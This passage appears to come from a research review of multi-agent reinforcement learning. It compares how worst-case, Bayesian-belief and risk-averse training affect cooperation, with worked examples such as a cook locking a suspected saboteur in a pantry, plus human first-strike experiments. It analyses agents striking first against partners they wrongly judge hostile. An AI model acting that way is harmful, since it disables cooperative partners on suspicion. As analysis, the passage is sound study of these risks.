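CoMeDi was the strongest of the other methods, despite how its agents behaved at the plate dispenser. That behavior occurred when CoMeDi's own agents played one another in cramped room, whereas this comparison tested a separate learner that had trained with them. A learner can apparently pick up useful habits from partners that sometimes sabotage it, as long as they also cooperate often enough.

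The comparison with Minimax Return is more relevant to worst-case training. This method uses the same repeated process as ROTATE, but its teammates minimise the learner's return. It had the highest score in Asymmetric Advantages, a kitchen where the cooks share only the pots on the counter between them and each has everything else it needs on its own side. It did worse than every other method in the food-gathering game and in Forced Coordination, where an agent needs its partner to earn anything.

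This pattern fits the explanation from the plates game. A learner that can make soup despite a saboteur can learn to cook alone, which is still useful with a friendly partner. But when the learner needs help to earn anything, training with a saboteur teaches it nothing, so the low scores in Forced Coordination look like incompetence. The high score in Asymmetric Advantages could hide some withdrawal because, as *ROTATE* notes, two cooks can do well there by working independently, though they earn more by coordinating. Both agents share a reward in all the tasks, so the scores cannot show how the learner treated its partner.

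GOAT and ROTATE prepare a learner for partners that act in good faith, and the rationality rule has much the same effect in a fully cooperative game. None of the three is presented as preparation for a real saboteur. In the coin game, every learner that Lauffer and colleagues tested earned 0.0 against an unrestricted attacker, including those trained with rational adversaries. No policy could have done better, because the attacker collected no coins and scoring a point requires a coin from each player. In a game where the learner could defend itself, this lack of preparation might matter a great deal.

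## Training for uncertainty about whether a partner is hostile

An agent often cannot know beforehand whether its partner will help or sabotage it. Training only against saboteurs can make it too cautious or incompetent with a helper, while training only with good-faith partners leaves it with no defence against a saboteur. Another option is to train it with both and let it infer the partner's type from its behaviour. If this works, the agent cooperates with helpers and defends itself only when it has reason to.

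### Partner types and beliefs

*Byzantine Robust Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning as a Bayesian Game* (Li, Guo and colleagues, 2023) applies this idea to teams that may contain a traitor. Engineers call a failure "Byzantine" when a component may do anything, including act maliciously, and the other components lack information about which one has failed.

In a Bayesian game, each player has a type that the others cannot see. Here an agent's type is 0 if it is cooperative and 1 if it is a traitor. Types stay fixed throughout the episode, and at most one agent is a traitor. An adversary chooses the traitor's actions to minimise the team's return, while the other agents follow their own policies.

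Let θ be the list of everyone's types. An agent starts with a prior belief $p(\theta)$, which says how likely each list is before anything has happened. It then updates this to $p(\theta\mid H)$, where $H$ is the history of what it has observed and done. Li, Guo and colleagues use the two beliefs to define two kinds of robustness. An "ex ante" policy weights the types by the prior throughout the episode:

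$$\max_{\pi}\;\sum_{\theta} p(\theta)\,\min_{\hat\pi} V_\theta(\pi,\hat\pi)$$

An "ex interim" policy weights them by the current belief:

$$\max_{\pi}\;\sum_{\theta} p(\theta\mid H)\,\min_{\hat\pi} V_\theta(\pi,\hat\pi)$$

$V_\theta$ is the team's expected return when the types are θ, and $\hat\pi$ is the traitor's policy. The minimum is inside the sum, so the agent assumes that a traitor would do as much harm as possible, but not that there is one. M3DDPG, by comparison, trains each agent as if all the others were hostile.

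A cook with an ex ante policy might know that one helper in ten is a saboteur and set its level of caution accordingly. It would still assume one in ten after an hour of faultless help. A cook with an ex interim policy would become less cautious over that hour, or more cautious if the helper kept spilling the soup.

The contrast is less sharp than it sounds, because a plan made before the shift can include an instruction such as "guard the stock after the second spill". A perfect planner that maximised its expected return in advance would therefore act on the updated belief anyway. The ex ante definition excludes this by applying the prior again at every point in the episode.

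### How a clumsy act changes the belief

Suppose the two cooks work together for a few rounds before they reach the pantry decision. A hostile partner spills soup in 60% of rounds, and a cooperative but clumsy one in 15%. The agent starts with a 10% belief that its partner is hostile, and then the partner, who is in fact cooperative, spills some soup. By Bayes' rule, the new belief is:

$$\frac{0.1\times 0.6}{0.1\times 0.6+0.9\times 0.15}=\frac{0.06}{0.195}\approx 31\%$$

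A spill is four times as likely from a hostile partner as from a cooperative one, so it multiplies the odds of hostility by four. A round without a spill multiplies them by 0.4/0.85, or about 0.47. If a hostile partner always attacks at the pantry and a cooperative one never does, the probability that the partner is hostile can be used as the attack probability in the one-round pantry game, where the agent guards above 25% and strikes above 75%.

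| What the partner has done | Belief and action, 10% prior | Belief and action, one-third prior |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing yet | 10%, work openly | 33%, guard |
| One spill | 31%, guard | 67%, guard |
| One spill, then a clean round | 17%, work openly | 48%, guard |
| Two spills | 64%, guard | 89%, strike |
| Three spills | 88%, strike | 97%, strike |

With the 10% prior, the agent guards for one round after a single accident, then trusts the helper again after a clean round. With the one-third prior, the agent is already guarding when the helper arrives, and it locks the helper in the pantry after two accidents. The reasoning is correct in both columns. A clumsy helper spills in both of its first two rounds about once in 44 times, and when that happens the agent can't tell it from a hostile one.

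### The dominance result

Li, Guo and colleagues prove that the ex interim policy eventually does at least as well as the ex ante policy, whatever the true types are and even when each policy faces the traitor that harms it most. The result requires a finite number of types and a prior that gives each one a positive probability. It holds only as time goes to infinity, when the belief has converged on the true types, because a policy that is optimal for those types cannot do worse than one that still hedges between possible types.

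The theorem's guarantee applies only eventually, so it does not limit what the agent does in the early rounds, while its belief is still wrong. This matters a great deal for preemptive hostility, because a first strike is by definition an early move. For example, a cook that locked up every helper who spilled twice would do that harm before the guarantee applied, even if it worked perfectly with all the others.

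The proof also relies on the belief converging, which can happen only if different types behave differently. If a traitor copies a good teammate for the first nine minutes of a ten-minute episode, its behavior during those nine minutes provides no evidence for updating the belief by Bayes' rule.

The agents cannot apply Bayes' rule exactly because they don't know one another's policies. Li, Guo and colleagues therefore train a neural network to estimate the types from an agent's observations, using the true types as labels. They update the adversary more often than the team, so the team always faces one that has had time to adapt.

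Half the training episodes have no traitor, and in the other half each agent is equally likely to be one. In a two-player game, an agent that is not the traitor should therefore start each episode believing there is a one-third chance that its partner is the traitor, which is the more pessimistic prior in the table. In a team of four, such an agent should start with a belief of 3/7, or 43%, that one of its three teammates is the traitor. These probabilities are high for most real teams. They suit an experiment that needs many episodes with traitors, but a developer who reused the network elsewhere would also get an agent trained to be this suspicious.

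### Tests with and without a traitor

Tests of the method used three games. In a matching game lasting 100 rounds, two players have to choose the same action in one state and different actions in the other. In a foraging game, four agents have to cooperate to collect food. The third game is a StarCraft battle of four marines against three, which becomes an even fight if one of the four turns traitor.

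To test the teams with a traitor, the researchers froze each trained team and trained a new adversary to control one of its members. They repeated this for every member and for five training runs. In all three games, the ex interim teams came close to the highest reward possible under attack. They did about as well as teams whose agents knew everyone's true type, and much better than the ex ante teams. Without a traitor, they earned about the same reward as MAPPO, the ordinary cooperative learner the method builds on.

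Selection accounts for some of the encouraging result without a traitor. During training, Li, Guo and colleagues saved a version of the team only when its robustness had improved and its cooperative reward had not fallen. They also gave M3DDPG the largest perturbation that still allowed the best cooperative score. Both choices are sensible for getting a good policy, but they make the comparison unsuitable for measuring how much cooperation usually suffers when agents train with traitors.

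The comparison between ex interim and ex ante teams has a similar complication. In the published settings, the policy uses a plain network and the belief uses a recurrent one, which carries information forward from earlier steps. Removing the belief therefore seems to also remove the agent's memory, so some of the ex interim teams' advantage may come simply from having memory.

The StarCraft recordings help show what the belief is for. In one battle, a traitor walked away from the fight and drew two M3DDPG agents after it, which left their remaining teammate facing three enemies alone. In another, a traitor moved forward as if to help. Two wounded agents from an ex ante team fell back, apparently expecting it to cover them, and the enemy killed another badly wounded teammate. The ex interim agents had stopped relying on the traitor but still relied on one another. Their weaker members retreated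 while a healthy one shielded them, and they concentrated their fire on one enemy at a time.

The researchers also tried false observations, teammates that acted at random, and traitors trained against other methods. On average across all the disturbances, the ex interim teams beat the other methods by 5.81% in the matching game, 5.88% in foraging and 25.45% in StarCraft.

An agent that wrongly believed a loyal teammate was a traitor would defend itself needlessly. In the matching game, the best defence against a traitor is to choose at random, which succeeds in about half the rounds, so this mistake would lose the agent about half its reward. A loss that large would have been obvious in the tests without a traitor, so false alarms were probably rare among teammates that had trained together. The researchers did not test unfamiliar loyal teammates. The randomly acting teammates come closest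 to a clumsy helper, but the researchers reported only the team's reward, not what the agents believed about these teammates.

Like the earlier StarCraft tests, these games could not have revealed preemptive hostility. The foraging game had collisions switched off so that a traitor could not block its teammates, but this also kept loyal agents from blocking a suspect.

### Training against the worst prior

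A method that depends on a prior needs somebody to choose one. Villin and colleagues avoid the choice by training against whichever prior is worst for the policy. Their agents do not estimate their partner's type explicitly, though a policy with memory can still learn to adapt to it. If β(σ) is the probability of meeting partner σ, the agent and an imaginary opponent called "nature" play this game:

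$$\max_{\pi}\;\min_{\beta}\;\sum_{\sigma}\beta(\sigma)\,U(\pi,\sigma)$$

With a finite set of partners, the game has the same value whichever side commits first. Nature can put all its weight on a single partner, so the policy that solves the game has the usual maximin guarantee that it scores at least this value with every partner.

An agent trained for the worst prior after that prior has been found may still miss the best guaranteed score. In the one-round pantry game, a worst prior has attackers three times in four, and guarding and striking both average 3 under it. But if every partner attacks, guarding yields only 2, so only striking guarantees 3. Villin and colleagues therefore adjust the policy and the prior together after each batch of games. In the cooking experiments, the program still picks a random partner 5% of the time so that it keeps track of partners with little weight in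 the prior.

In the pantry game, the partner attacks one time in four under the regret version's prior, compared with at least three times in four under the utility version's. Nature maximizes regret by keeping the agent unsure whether to guard. If nearly every partner attacked, the right response would be too easy to find. The choice of objective therefore affects how often the agent trains with hostile partners.

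The guarantee covers only the training partners, but Villin and colleagues extend it to others that behave similarly. If every new partner is within a distance ε of some training partner, the guaranteed score falls by at most:

$$\frac{\epsilon\,T^2\,M}{2}$$

Here $T$ is the number of steps and $M$ is the largest reward in a single step. The bound is correct but very loose. In the three-round prisoner's dilemma, ε is 0.5 and $M$ is 5, so the bound allows a guaranteed score of 3 to fall by 11.25. Scores in that game can't go below 0, so the bound rules out nothing. The maximin policy's worst score stayed at 3.00 with the new partners because its worst partner was always a copy of itself, not because of the bound.

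Its good average with unfamiliar partners also needs careful interpretation. *A Minimax-Bayes Approach to Ad Hoc Teamwork* (2024), an earlier draft of the study, used only four training partners, three of which cooperated at least until the agent defected. With these partners, the maximin policy averaged 6.82, compared with 10.0 for a policy trained on a uniform mix, so its caution reduced the return by about a third. With 32 randomly generated partners, the maximin policy did better, averaging 8.65 compared with 7.74. Randomly generated partners don't consistently reward cooperation or punish defection, so defecting against them usually earns a higher return. The second test therefore favoured a policy that defects, and a high score on it is little evidence of good cooperation.

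The cooking results are stronger evidence, because the players have to produce soup to score. Villin and colleagues used unfamiliar partners they had trained, as well as partners from Melting Pot, a public collection of multi-agent tests. The table shows averages over two kitchens and three training runs.

| Training method | Average score | Score with the worst partner | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|
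| Worst prior, utility version | 273.8 | 224.9 | 118.0 |
| Worst prior, regret version | 206.8 | 148.7 | 187.1 |
| Uniform mix of partners | 171.8 | 106.3 | 228.1 |
| Earlier versions of itself | 121.5 | 40.7 | 294.8 |
| Self-play | 101.2 | 29.0 | 293.4 |

The utility version scored best on every measure, including the one the regret version was trained to improve. The gaps are several times the uncertainty between runs. In this experiment, training for the worst mixture of partners also produced the best policy for ordinary partners.

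Some of the training partners may have been mildly hostile. The researchers gave each one a reward equal to its own points plus a random weight, between −0.2 and 1.2, times the other player's points, with an extra adjustment for losses. About one time in seven the weight is negative, and the partner gains slightly when the other cook scores less. But it gains far more by delivering soup itself, so it is closer to a rival than a saboteur.

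### Using past behaviour to limit the worst case

A developer may have records of how a partner behaved before. The obvious approach is to train a model that imitates the partner and then train the agent to do well with the model. Wu, Tang and colleagues (2023), in *Conservative Offline Policy Adaptation in Multi-Agent Games*, show that this can go badly wrong, because the model has to guess what the partner does in situations that the records don't cover. They instead take the worst case over every partner model that agrees with the records:

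$$\max_{\pi}\;\min_{\mu\in C_D}\;U(\pi,\mu)$$

$C_D$ is the set of partner policies that match the recorded behaviour in every recorded situation. The agent assumes that the partner will act as recorded in those situations and assumes the worst case in all others.

In their maze example, two players race to collect a prize, with larger prizes further away. Whoever arrives first wins the prize, and the other loses the same amount. In one version, the records contain only games in which the opponent took a long route. An agent trained with the imitation model assumed that the opponent always did so, and tried for a prize of 16. The real opponent took a short route in response, and the agent lost 4. The conservative agent settled for a safe prize of 1. In another version, the opponent in the records took the long route even when the agent went for the 16. The conservative agent then went for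 the 16 and won, while an agent trained for the worst case without records still settled for 1.

By the same reasoning, whether the agent strikes first depends on what the records cover. Suppose the helper can see how the agent is working before it responds. If the records show that the helper cooperates when the agent works openly, the agent can count on 10, so it works openly. If they cover only guarded work, the helper could attack when the agent works openly, so the agent guards and earns 6. If there are no records, the agent faces the full worst case and strikes first, locking up the helper for a certain 3. Wu and colleagues use the term "risk-free deviation" for leaving the recorded situations because even the worst outcome elsewhere is better. Locking up the helper would qualify whenever the recorded alternatives were worth less than 3.

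It is hard to make a neural network agree exactly with the records, so the algorithm trains a hostile partner model with a penalty for departing from them. Wu and colleagues prove a limit on the resulting loss, but this limit is useful only if the model matches the real partner extremely closely. With a discount factor of 0.99 and a KL divergence of 0.01 between them, the limit is about 28 times the largest possible return.

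The experiments are more informative than the limit. In predator-prey, predators trained with the conservative method earned 34.6 per episode, using records of only ten games in which the prey had faced random opponents. That is about the same as the 34.3 earned by predators that trained directly against the real prey. Training with an imitation model gave 21.3, and worst-case training without records gave 29.7. In simulated football, the conservative method had the highest win rate against 17 of 20 opponents and tied for the highest against another.

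These experiments all use competitive games, so they show only that records can make an agent less cautious when it exploits an opponent. Whether records also make an agent more willing to rely on a helper has not been tested. The method also needs records of the relevant situations. *Conservative Equilibrium Discovery in Offline Game-Theoretic Multiagent Reinforcement Learning* (2026), which studies how to solve games from records alone, describes it as infeasible in large games for records to fully cover any policy and every way one player might depart from it. An agent may therefore have thousands of hours of records but none that show how its partner behaves in a particular situation, such as near an unlocked pantry.

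### When beliefs fail to prevent needless defence

A prior that overestimates the chance of hostility makes a false accusation more likely, however carefully the agent updates it. If the agent's model of a cooperative partner is correct, the chance that such a partner's behaviour ever raises the odds of hostility by a factor of *k* or more is at most 1/*k*, however long the game lasts. With a 10% prior, the odds must rise 27-fold to reach the 75% threshold for striking, so the chance that a cooperative partner ever reaches it is at most one in 27. With a one-third prior, the odds need to rise only sixfold, so the limit is one in six, and with an even prior it is one in three.

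That protection disappears if the agent misjudges how clumsy a cooperative partner can be. In the soup example, the agent's belief drifts towards hostility with any partner that spills in more than about 35% of rounds. A helper that spills in 40% of rounds fits the agent's model of a saboteur better than its model of a clumsy friend, so further evidence makes the agent more certain of the wrong answer. This could easily happen to a belief network trained only with skilled teammates and outright traitors, since a beginner resembles neither.

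If a saboteur spills exactly as often as a clumsy helper, spills don't help the agent tell them apart, and its belief stays at its prior. An agent with a one-third prior that its partner is hostile then guards against everyone, while one with a 10% prior works openly with everyone, including the saboteur. The agent's own caution can also prevent it from learning. A cook that won't let the helper touch the soup never finds out whether the helper would have spilled it, and may keep guarding it for the whole shift.

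Beliefs also don't help if the agent must act before it has any evidence. In the one-round pantry game, the current belief is the prior, so ex ante and ex interim policies are identical. In the twenty-round version, suppose a hostile partner always attacks and the agent can either strike at once or wait and strike only after an attack. An agent that maximises its expected return then works openly at first unless its belief in hostility is above 87%, and strikes at once only above 96%, because one round will reveal which partner it has. This argument is weaker if a saboteur might wait for a better moment, since a peaceful first round would then be little evidence that the partner is harmless. Striking at once also stops the agent from learning more, because a helper locked in the pantry cannot show that it was harmless.

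## Limited worst-case training that improved cooperation

The strongest evidence against the expectation that worst-case training harms cooperation is Qu and colleagues' work on what they call strategic risk aversion. Their agents prepare for bad behaviour by a partner, but only for behaviour fairly close to what the partner really does. In several tests, these agents did more of the shared work than ordinary agents and cooperated better with partners they had never met.

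### An adversary that has to resemble the real partner

With the KL penalty described earlier, the agent's full objective is:

$$\max_{\pi}\;\Big\{\min_{p}\Big[\,U(\pi,p)+\frac{1}{\tau}\,\mathrm{KL}(p,\sigma)\Big]+\epsilon\,\mathcal{H}(\pi)\Big\}$$

As before, $p$ is the adversary's version of the partner and $\sigma$ is the real partner's current policy. The KL divergence is the average, over the actions $p$ takes, of the logarithm of each action's probability under $p$ divided by its probability under $\sigma$. It is zero when the two policies match and infinite if $p$ ever takes an action that $\sigma$ never takes. The last term rewards the agent for some randomness. $\mathcal{H}$ is the entropy of the agent's policy, which measures how unpredictable its actions are, and ε sets the amount of randomness.

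For a given action by the agent, the adversary's best choice is to multiply the probability of each partner action by $e^{-\tau u}$, where $u$ is the return the agent would get, and then rescale the probabilities to sum to one. Suppose a cook gets a return of 10 when the helper works and 4 when it idles, and the real helper idles 10% of the time. The imagined helper idles 17% of the time at τ = 0.1 and 69% of the time at τ = 0.5. No value of τ makes the imagined helper take an action that the real helper never takes.

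As τ goes to zero, the agents settle into an ordinary equilibrium. This is a Nash equilibrium if ε also goes to zero, meaning that no agent can gain by changing its policy alone. If ε stays above zero, the agents reach a noisy version of that equilibrium, where they favour better actions but sometimes take worse ones. Full worst-case play requires τ to grow without limit while ε goes to zero.

In *Tractable Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning through Behavioral Economics* (2025), Mazumdar, Panaganti and Shi present the equilibrium concept that spans the range between these limits. They wanted one that a computer could find efficiently, which is not generally possible for Nash equilibria. An earlier version, *Tractable Equilibrium Computation in Markov Games through Risk Aversion* (2024), tested the idea only on matching pennies and a small cliff-walking game, which provide little evidence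 about teamwork.

### Two robots pushing one object

Qu and colleagues give an example in which two robots push an object towards a target. If the robots apply forces $f_1$ and $f_2$ and the target is $a$, both receive the reward $-\tfrac12(f_1+f_2-a)^2$. Each also receives a penalty of $\tfrac12 f_i^2$ for its own effort.

An ordinary robot pushes with an average force of $a/3$, so the pair reaches only two thirds of the target. Each robot pays the full cost of pushing harder but ignores the benefit to the other one. If they could agree on a common force, they would choose $0.4a$ each. With strategic risk aversion, the average force is:

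$$\frac{a}{3-\tau\epsilon/2}$$

The paper's main text omits the division by 2, but the derivation in its appendix includes it, and rederiving the result confirms the appendix. The table sets ε to 1 and leaves out a loss due to noise that is the same for every τ.

| τ | Force per robot | Force each robot plans for from its partner | Total force | Utility per robot |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.333*a* | 0.333*a* | 0.667*a* | −0.111*a*² |
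| 1 | 0.4*a* | 0.2*a* | 0.8*a* | −0.100*a*² |
| Just below 2 | 0.5*a* | 0 | *a* | −0.125*a*² |

At τ = 1, each robot plans for a partner that pushes half as hard as the real one, so it pushes with exactly the force the two would have agreed on. When τ is just below 2, each robot plans for a partner that does nothing. The object still reaches the target, but the extra effort outweighs the benefit. Cautious robots do better than ordinarily trained ones up to a τ of about 1.71.

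When τ is 2 or more, the example has no solution. The adversary can push the object ever further off target, and the damage grows at least as fast as the penalty, so the agent's worst case is infinitely bad.

Caution helps these robots because they had been pushing too little. If they had already been pushing with a force of 0.4*a*, any extra effort would have lowered their utility.

### What the theorems prove

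Qu and colleagues prove that, in a class of games, the expected shared reward rises as players become more risk-averse in this way. The shared reward in these games is a quadratic function of the sum of everyone's actions, as with the robots, and each player has a private penalty that grows with the square of its own action.

The result holds only while τ is small enough for the worst case to stay finite. It also covers only equilibria in which every player's actions follow a normal distribution, and there may be others. Most importantly, the theorem covers the shared reward before any deduction for effort. In the robot example, the shared reward keeps rising up to τ = 2, but the robots' utility starts to fall at τ = 1.

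The second theorem concerns free-riding in two-player games with a finite number of actions. Both players receive the same shared reward, which does not depend on who did what, and each pays a private cost for its own action. The amount of free-riding, δ, is the difference between the players' average costs. The theorem rules out any equilibrium with more free-riding than δ once:

$$\tau>\frac{2\,(\epsilon\ln n+v)\,(c_{\max}-c_{\min})^2}{\epsilon\,\delta^2}$$

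Here $n$ is the number of actions, $v$ is the range of possible payoffs, and $c_{\max}$ and $c_{\min}$ are the highest and lowest private costs. The proof works because a very cautious player hardly considers its real partner. Both players prepare for nearly the same worst case, so they do nearly the same amount of work.

In one of the paper's example games, both players get 1 if at least one of them works, and working reduces a player's payoff by 0.4. With ε at 0.2 and no risk aversion, the game has one equilibrium in which both work equally often and two in which one player does most of the work. As τ rises, the two unequal equilibria merge with the equal one and disappear.

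Solving the equilibrium conditions numerically puts the merger at a τ of about 0.83, whereas the theorem's formula requires a τ of about 62 to rule out a cost difference above 0.2. The proof appears to drop a factor of ε, and restoring it raises the required τ to about 308. The theorem is therefore good evidence that enough caution removes free-riding in such games, but a poor guide to how much is needed.

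The same game shows why removing free-riding matters most when partners change. In a lopsided equilibrium, one player works about 88% of the time and the other about 20%. Two players trained for the full worst case, with the same noise, would each work about 95% of the time. Their average utilities, calculated from the payoffs in the example, are:

| Pair | Average utility per player |
|---|---|
| A worker and a free-rider | 0.69 |
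| Two workers from different teams | 0.63 |
| Two free-riders from different teams | 0.27 |
| Two fully cautious players | 0.62 |

The cautious pair does worse than a worker and a free-rider, because both cautious players usually do work that only one of them needs to do. But shuffling the ordinary players into random pairs puts two free-riders together in a quarter of the pairs and lowers the overall average to 0.57, while shuffling the cautious players has no effect.

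### The training algorithm

The objective takes too much computation to calculate exactly for a neural network, because each update would require finding the worst partner again. Qu and colleagues instead train an adversary alongside each agent, using an algorithm called SRPO (strategically risk-averse policy optimization). SRPO builds on IPPO, a widely used method in which each agent improves its own policy in small steps, without a critic that takes the whole team's behavior as input.

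In each round of SRPO, the agent plays with its adversary in the partner's place. The program then makes the agent's actions that turned out better than expected more likely. It updates the adversary in the opposite direction, while the KL penalty pulls the adversary back towards the real partner's current policy. The real partner trains in the same way with its own adversary.

In the basic version of SRPO, the agent never plays with its real partner during training. M3DDPG, by contrast, trains agents with their real partners and adds hostility only in its calculations. An SRPO agent gets practice with cooperative behaviour only to the extent that its adversary resembles a cooperative partner. The penalty is therefore essential, because without it the adversary could sabotage the task and leave the agent with nothing to learn.

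### Results in three games

Qu and colleagues compared SRPO with IPPO, giving both the same number of interactions with each game. They trained many separate teams with each method and then paired agents from different teams without further training.

The first game was a simplified Overcooked kitchen on a five-by-five grid. Two agents carried onions from two sources to a pot. Both earned 1 point when either picked up an onion and 10 when either put one in the pot. Each agent lost 0.2 points from its own score whenever it moved, and collisions carried a 2-point penalty. These individual penalties gave each agent a reason to stand still and let its partner carry the onions.

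The researchers trained 30 teams with each method. IPPO always produced a team in which one agent avoided moving and collected the shared reward from its partner's work. When two idle agents from different teams were paired, they did badly. With SRPO, both agents carried onions. They earned more than the IPPO teams in training, and their scores hardly changed with unfamiliar partners. Free-riding persisted at low values of τ and disappeared at higher ones. Changing only the amount of noise in IPPO did not solve the problem.

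This is the clearest case of worst-case training improving cooperation, partly because the private costs make free-riding visible. However, the game was designed to encourage free-riding, so the result shows that SRPO can correct the problem but not how often it occurs elsewhere.

The second game was Tag, in which two chasers try to catch a faster runner. The researchers trained the runner first and froze it, so the chasers had only each other to adapt to. SRPO chasers scored slightly lower than IPPO chasers in training, but did better with unfamiliar partners, including free-riding IPPO chasers, and against a runner they had not trained with. Qu and colleagues attribute the lower training score to the game's structure, which does not meet the conditions of their first theorem.

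The paper also describes many of the IPPO chasers as free-riders, but the evidence is weaker than in the kitchen because the chasers lose nothing by making an effort. Cross-play scores were low for some combinations of agents and high for others. Free-riding would produce this pattern, but so would a division of labour. If one chaser in each team learned to drive the runner and the other learned to cut it off, two drivers from different teams would also do badly together.

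The third game was a small version of Hanabi, a cooperative card game in which players see everyone's cards except their own and give each other a limited number of hints. Teams often develop private meanings for these hints that outsiders don't understand. When players from different training runs played together, SRPO teams lost some of their score, but less than IPPO teams did, in both the two-player and four-player games.

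Hanabi has no private costs either, so the improvement there probably has little to do with laziness. An adversary that sometimes departs from the partner's usual hints makes it risky to rely on a private code. The researchers used a τ of 0.01 in Hanabi and 10 in the other two games, so the method needs tuning for each task.

IPPO was the only main baseline in all three games. Qu and colleagues did not test SRPO against methods that train with varied partners or with adversaries restricted to competent play, such as *ROTATE*. The comparison is weakest in Hanabi, where they acknowledge that earlier work had already improved IPPO's results with unfamiliar partners by tuning its noise. They used the same low noise setting for both methods in Hanabi and tested other settings only in Overcooked and Tag. A better-tuned IPPO might have narrowed the gap.

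### Language models solving maths problems together

Qu and colleagues also trained pairs of small language models to solve grade-school maths problems from the GSM8K dataset. Each model first answered alone. In two further rounds, it saw both models' previous answers and could revise its own. The researchers then paired models of different sizes that had trained separately with the same method. They counted a problem as solved only if both models finished with the right answer. The table lists model sizes in billions of parameters.

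| Model sizes | IPPO | SRPO | Relative improvement |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 and 0.6 | 0.605 | 0.622 | 2.81% |
| 0.5 and 3 | 0.651 | 0.686 | 5.38% |
| 0.5 and 4 | 0.846 | 0.873 | 3.19% |
| 0.6 and 3 | 0.573 | 0.616 | 7.50% |
| 0.6 and 4 | 0.711 | 0.848 | 19.27% |
| 3 and 4 | 0.709 | 0.732 | 3.24% |

SRPO scored higher in all six pairings, by 13.7 percentage points in one and by 1.7 to 4.3 points in the others. The published results have no error bars, and scores also varied for reasons unrelated to SRPO. For example, with either method, the 4-billion-parameter model did much better alongside the smallest model than alongside the 3-billion-parameter one. The results are early but encouraging, and mainly suggest that SRPO can run on language models.

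In a second test, each trained model debated an untrained one from a different family, and the researchers scored only the trained model's answers. SRPO improved accuracy by 1.6 to 8.4 points. Accuracy before any debate was about the same with both methods, so the improvement seems to come from how the trained models handle a partner's answers.

It is less clear whether the models handle their partners' answers more wisely or pay less attention to them. The worst partner in a debate argues for a wrong answer, so ignoring it is a good defence. Paying less attention would be a mild form of withdrawal. The results with trained partners suggest that the models did not ignore their partners entirely, since a weaker model often needs its partner's help to reach the right answer. Counting how often each model dropped a correct answer, and how often it adopted one, would help settle the question.

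### Why caution led to more work

In the kitchen and robot examples, the most damaging thing a partner can plausibly do is stop working. An agent that prepares for this has to do more of the work itself, which makes it a better partner. The extra work is useful because each onion counts even if the partner brings none, and a harder push moves the object further whatever the other robot does.

The same caution has the opposite effect when a task needs both agents. In the Stag Hunt, where a shared stag pays 4 and a hare pays 3, an ordinary agent hunts stag once it is 75% sure of its partner. An agent with the KL-limited objective that has to settle on one animal needs to be this sure:

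$$\frac{1-e^{-3\tau}}{1-e^{-4\tau}}$$

At τ = 0.5 this is 90%, and at τ = 1 it is 97%. One hunter cannot make up for a missing partner by working harder, so the cautious agent hunts hare instead. The agent relies less on its partner in both settings, which looks like generosity in the kitchen and withdrawal in the hunt.

*Strategically Robust Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning with Linear Function Approximation* found this withdrawal in trained agents, using the same family of objectives. In a Stag Hunt on a nine-by-nine grid, the least risk-averse teams learned to hunt stag and earned about 60 points. The most risk-averse teams hunted hare and earned about 20. (In that paper's experiments, low values of τ mean more caution, the reverse of the scale used here.)

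When the researchers made a partner repeat a useless move some of the time, the hare hunters kept most of their return, whereas the stag hunters lost a lot of theirs. This test measures the share of its original return that each team keeps, so a team that stays at 20 ranks above one that drops from 60 to 30, even though the first team still earns less.

In Overcooked, the same study found that teams got similar returns with familiar partners at every level of risk aversion. When a partner made the useless move in 30% of steps, moderately cautious teams retained 60% to 80% of their return, while ordinary teams retained less than 40%. In the study's other game, the same kind of caution reduced the return by two thirds, so the structure of the task matters at least as much as the training method.

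Ganguly and colleagues prove a similar result for the Stag Hunt with a different measure of risk, showing that any caution about returns raises the confidence an agent needs before it will cooperate. They therefore apply caution to learning and leave the returns unchanged. They multiply each update to the agent's policy by $1/(1+\beta v)$, where β sets the degree of caution and $v$ measures how unpredictable the partner has recently been. If the partner cooperates half the time, $v$ is 0.25, so with β = 4 the updates are half their normal size. A few accidental defections then have less effect on the agent's willingness to cooperate. They report that agents trained this way kept cooperating almost all the time under heavy noise that made ordinary learners stop, although the method failed when partners changed too drastically.

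### A harmless partner that sometimes makes mistakes

None of these experiments could have revealed preemptive hostility, because no agent could disable another. In the kitchen, an agent preparing for an idle partner could only work harder or get in the partner's way. Disabling an idle partner would not have protected the agent anyway, since the partner would still be doing nothing.

The pantry game, which does allow a first strike, suggests what the KL penalty would change. If the real partner never attacks, the adversary cannot introduce an attack, and the agent works openly at every value of τ. An agent trained for the full worst case would lock up the same partner. If the partner attacks one time in a hundred, an agent that must choose a single action works openly up to a τ of about 0.26, guards from there to about 4.6, and strikes above that. These values can't be compared with the settings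 in the experiments, because the effect of τ depends on the size of the rewards.

This protection for harmless partners is weaker in practice, because SRPO usually trains with some noise. When ε is above zero, every equilibrium policy takes every available action with at least a small probability. A harmless partner would therefore occasionally attack by accident, and with a large enough τ, those accidents would be a reason to strike first.

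## First strikes by people and learning agents in games that allow them

A few experiments have given people, reinforcement learning agents or language models a way to disable or attack a partner. As far as the published accounts show, none of these subjects was trained against a worst case, so their behaviour shows how readily first strikes occur without such training, not what the training does. Some of the experiments with people also distinguished strikes made out of fear from strikes made for gain, which none of the studies of robust agents did.

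### People with a red button

Simunovic, Mifune and Yamagishi (2013), in *Preemptive strike*, paired people who knew nothing about each other and gave each of them 1,500 yen. Each could press a button on a computer screen within 60 seconds. If neither pressed it, both kept all their money. Whoever pressed first paid 100 yen, cost the other player 1,000 yen and disabled the other player's button.

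Each player got 1,500 yen if neither pressed the button, and pressing could never earn a player more than that. A player might still press for protection, or out of what the researchers call spite, to finish 900 yen ahead of the other. In their first study, half of the 32 people who played this game pressed.

To find out why, the researchers ran a one-sided version in which only one player in each pair could press. That player could not be attacked but could still finish 900 yen ahead by pressing. Only 1 of 26 people attacked. If spite had caused most of the attacks in the two-sided game, roughly as many people should have attacked in this one.

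Some people may find it more shameful to attack somebody who can't hit back, so the one-sided game could understate spite a little, but that is unlikely to explain a drop from 50% to 4%. Most attackers in the two-sided game seem to have harmed a stranger, at a cost to themselves, only because the stranger could harm them, which is preemptive hostility as defined here.

### Whether the fear was reasonable

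In *The Preemptive Strike Game*, a thesis on the experiments, Simunovic describes holding back as the choice that maximises a player's benefit and says that players had no reasonable expectation of an attack. That would be right if nearly everyone held back, but many didn't.

Suppose the other player presses with probability *q*, and two players who both press are equally likely to be first. Pressing earns 1,400 yen against somebody who holds back, and an average of 950 yen against somebody who also presses. The average earnings are:

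- hold back: 1,500 − 1,000*q*
- press: 1,400 − 450*q*

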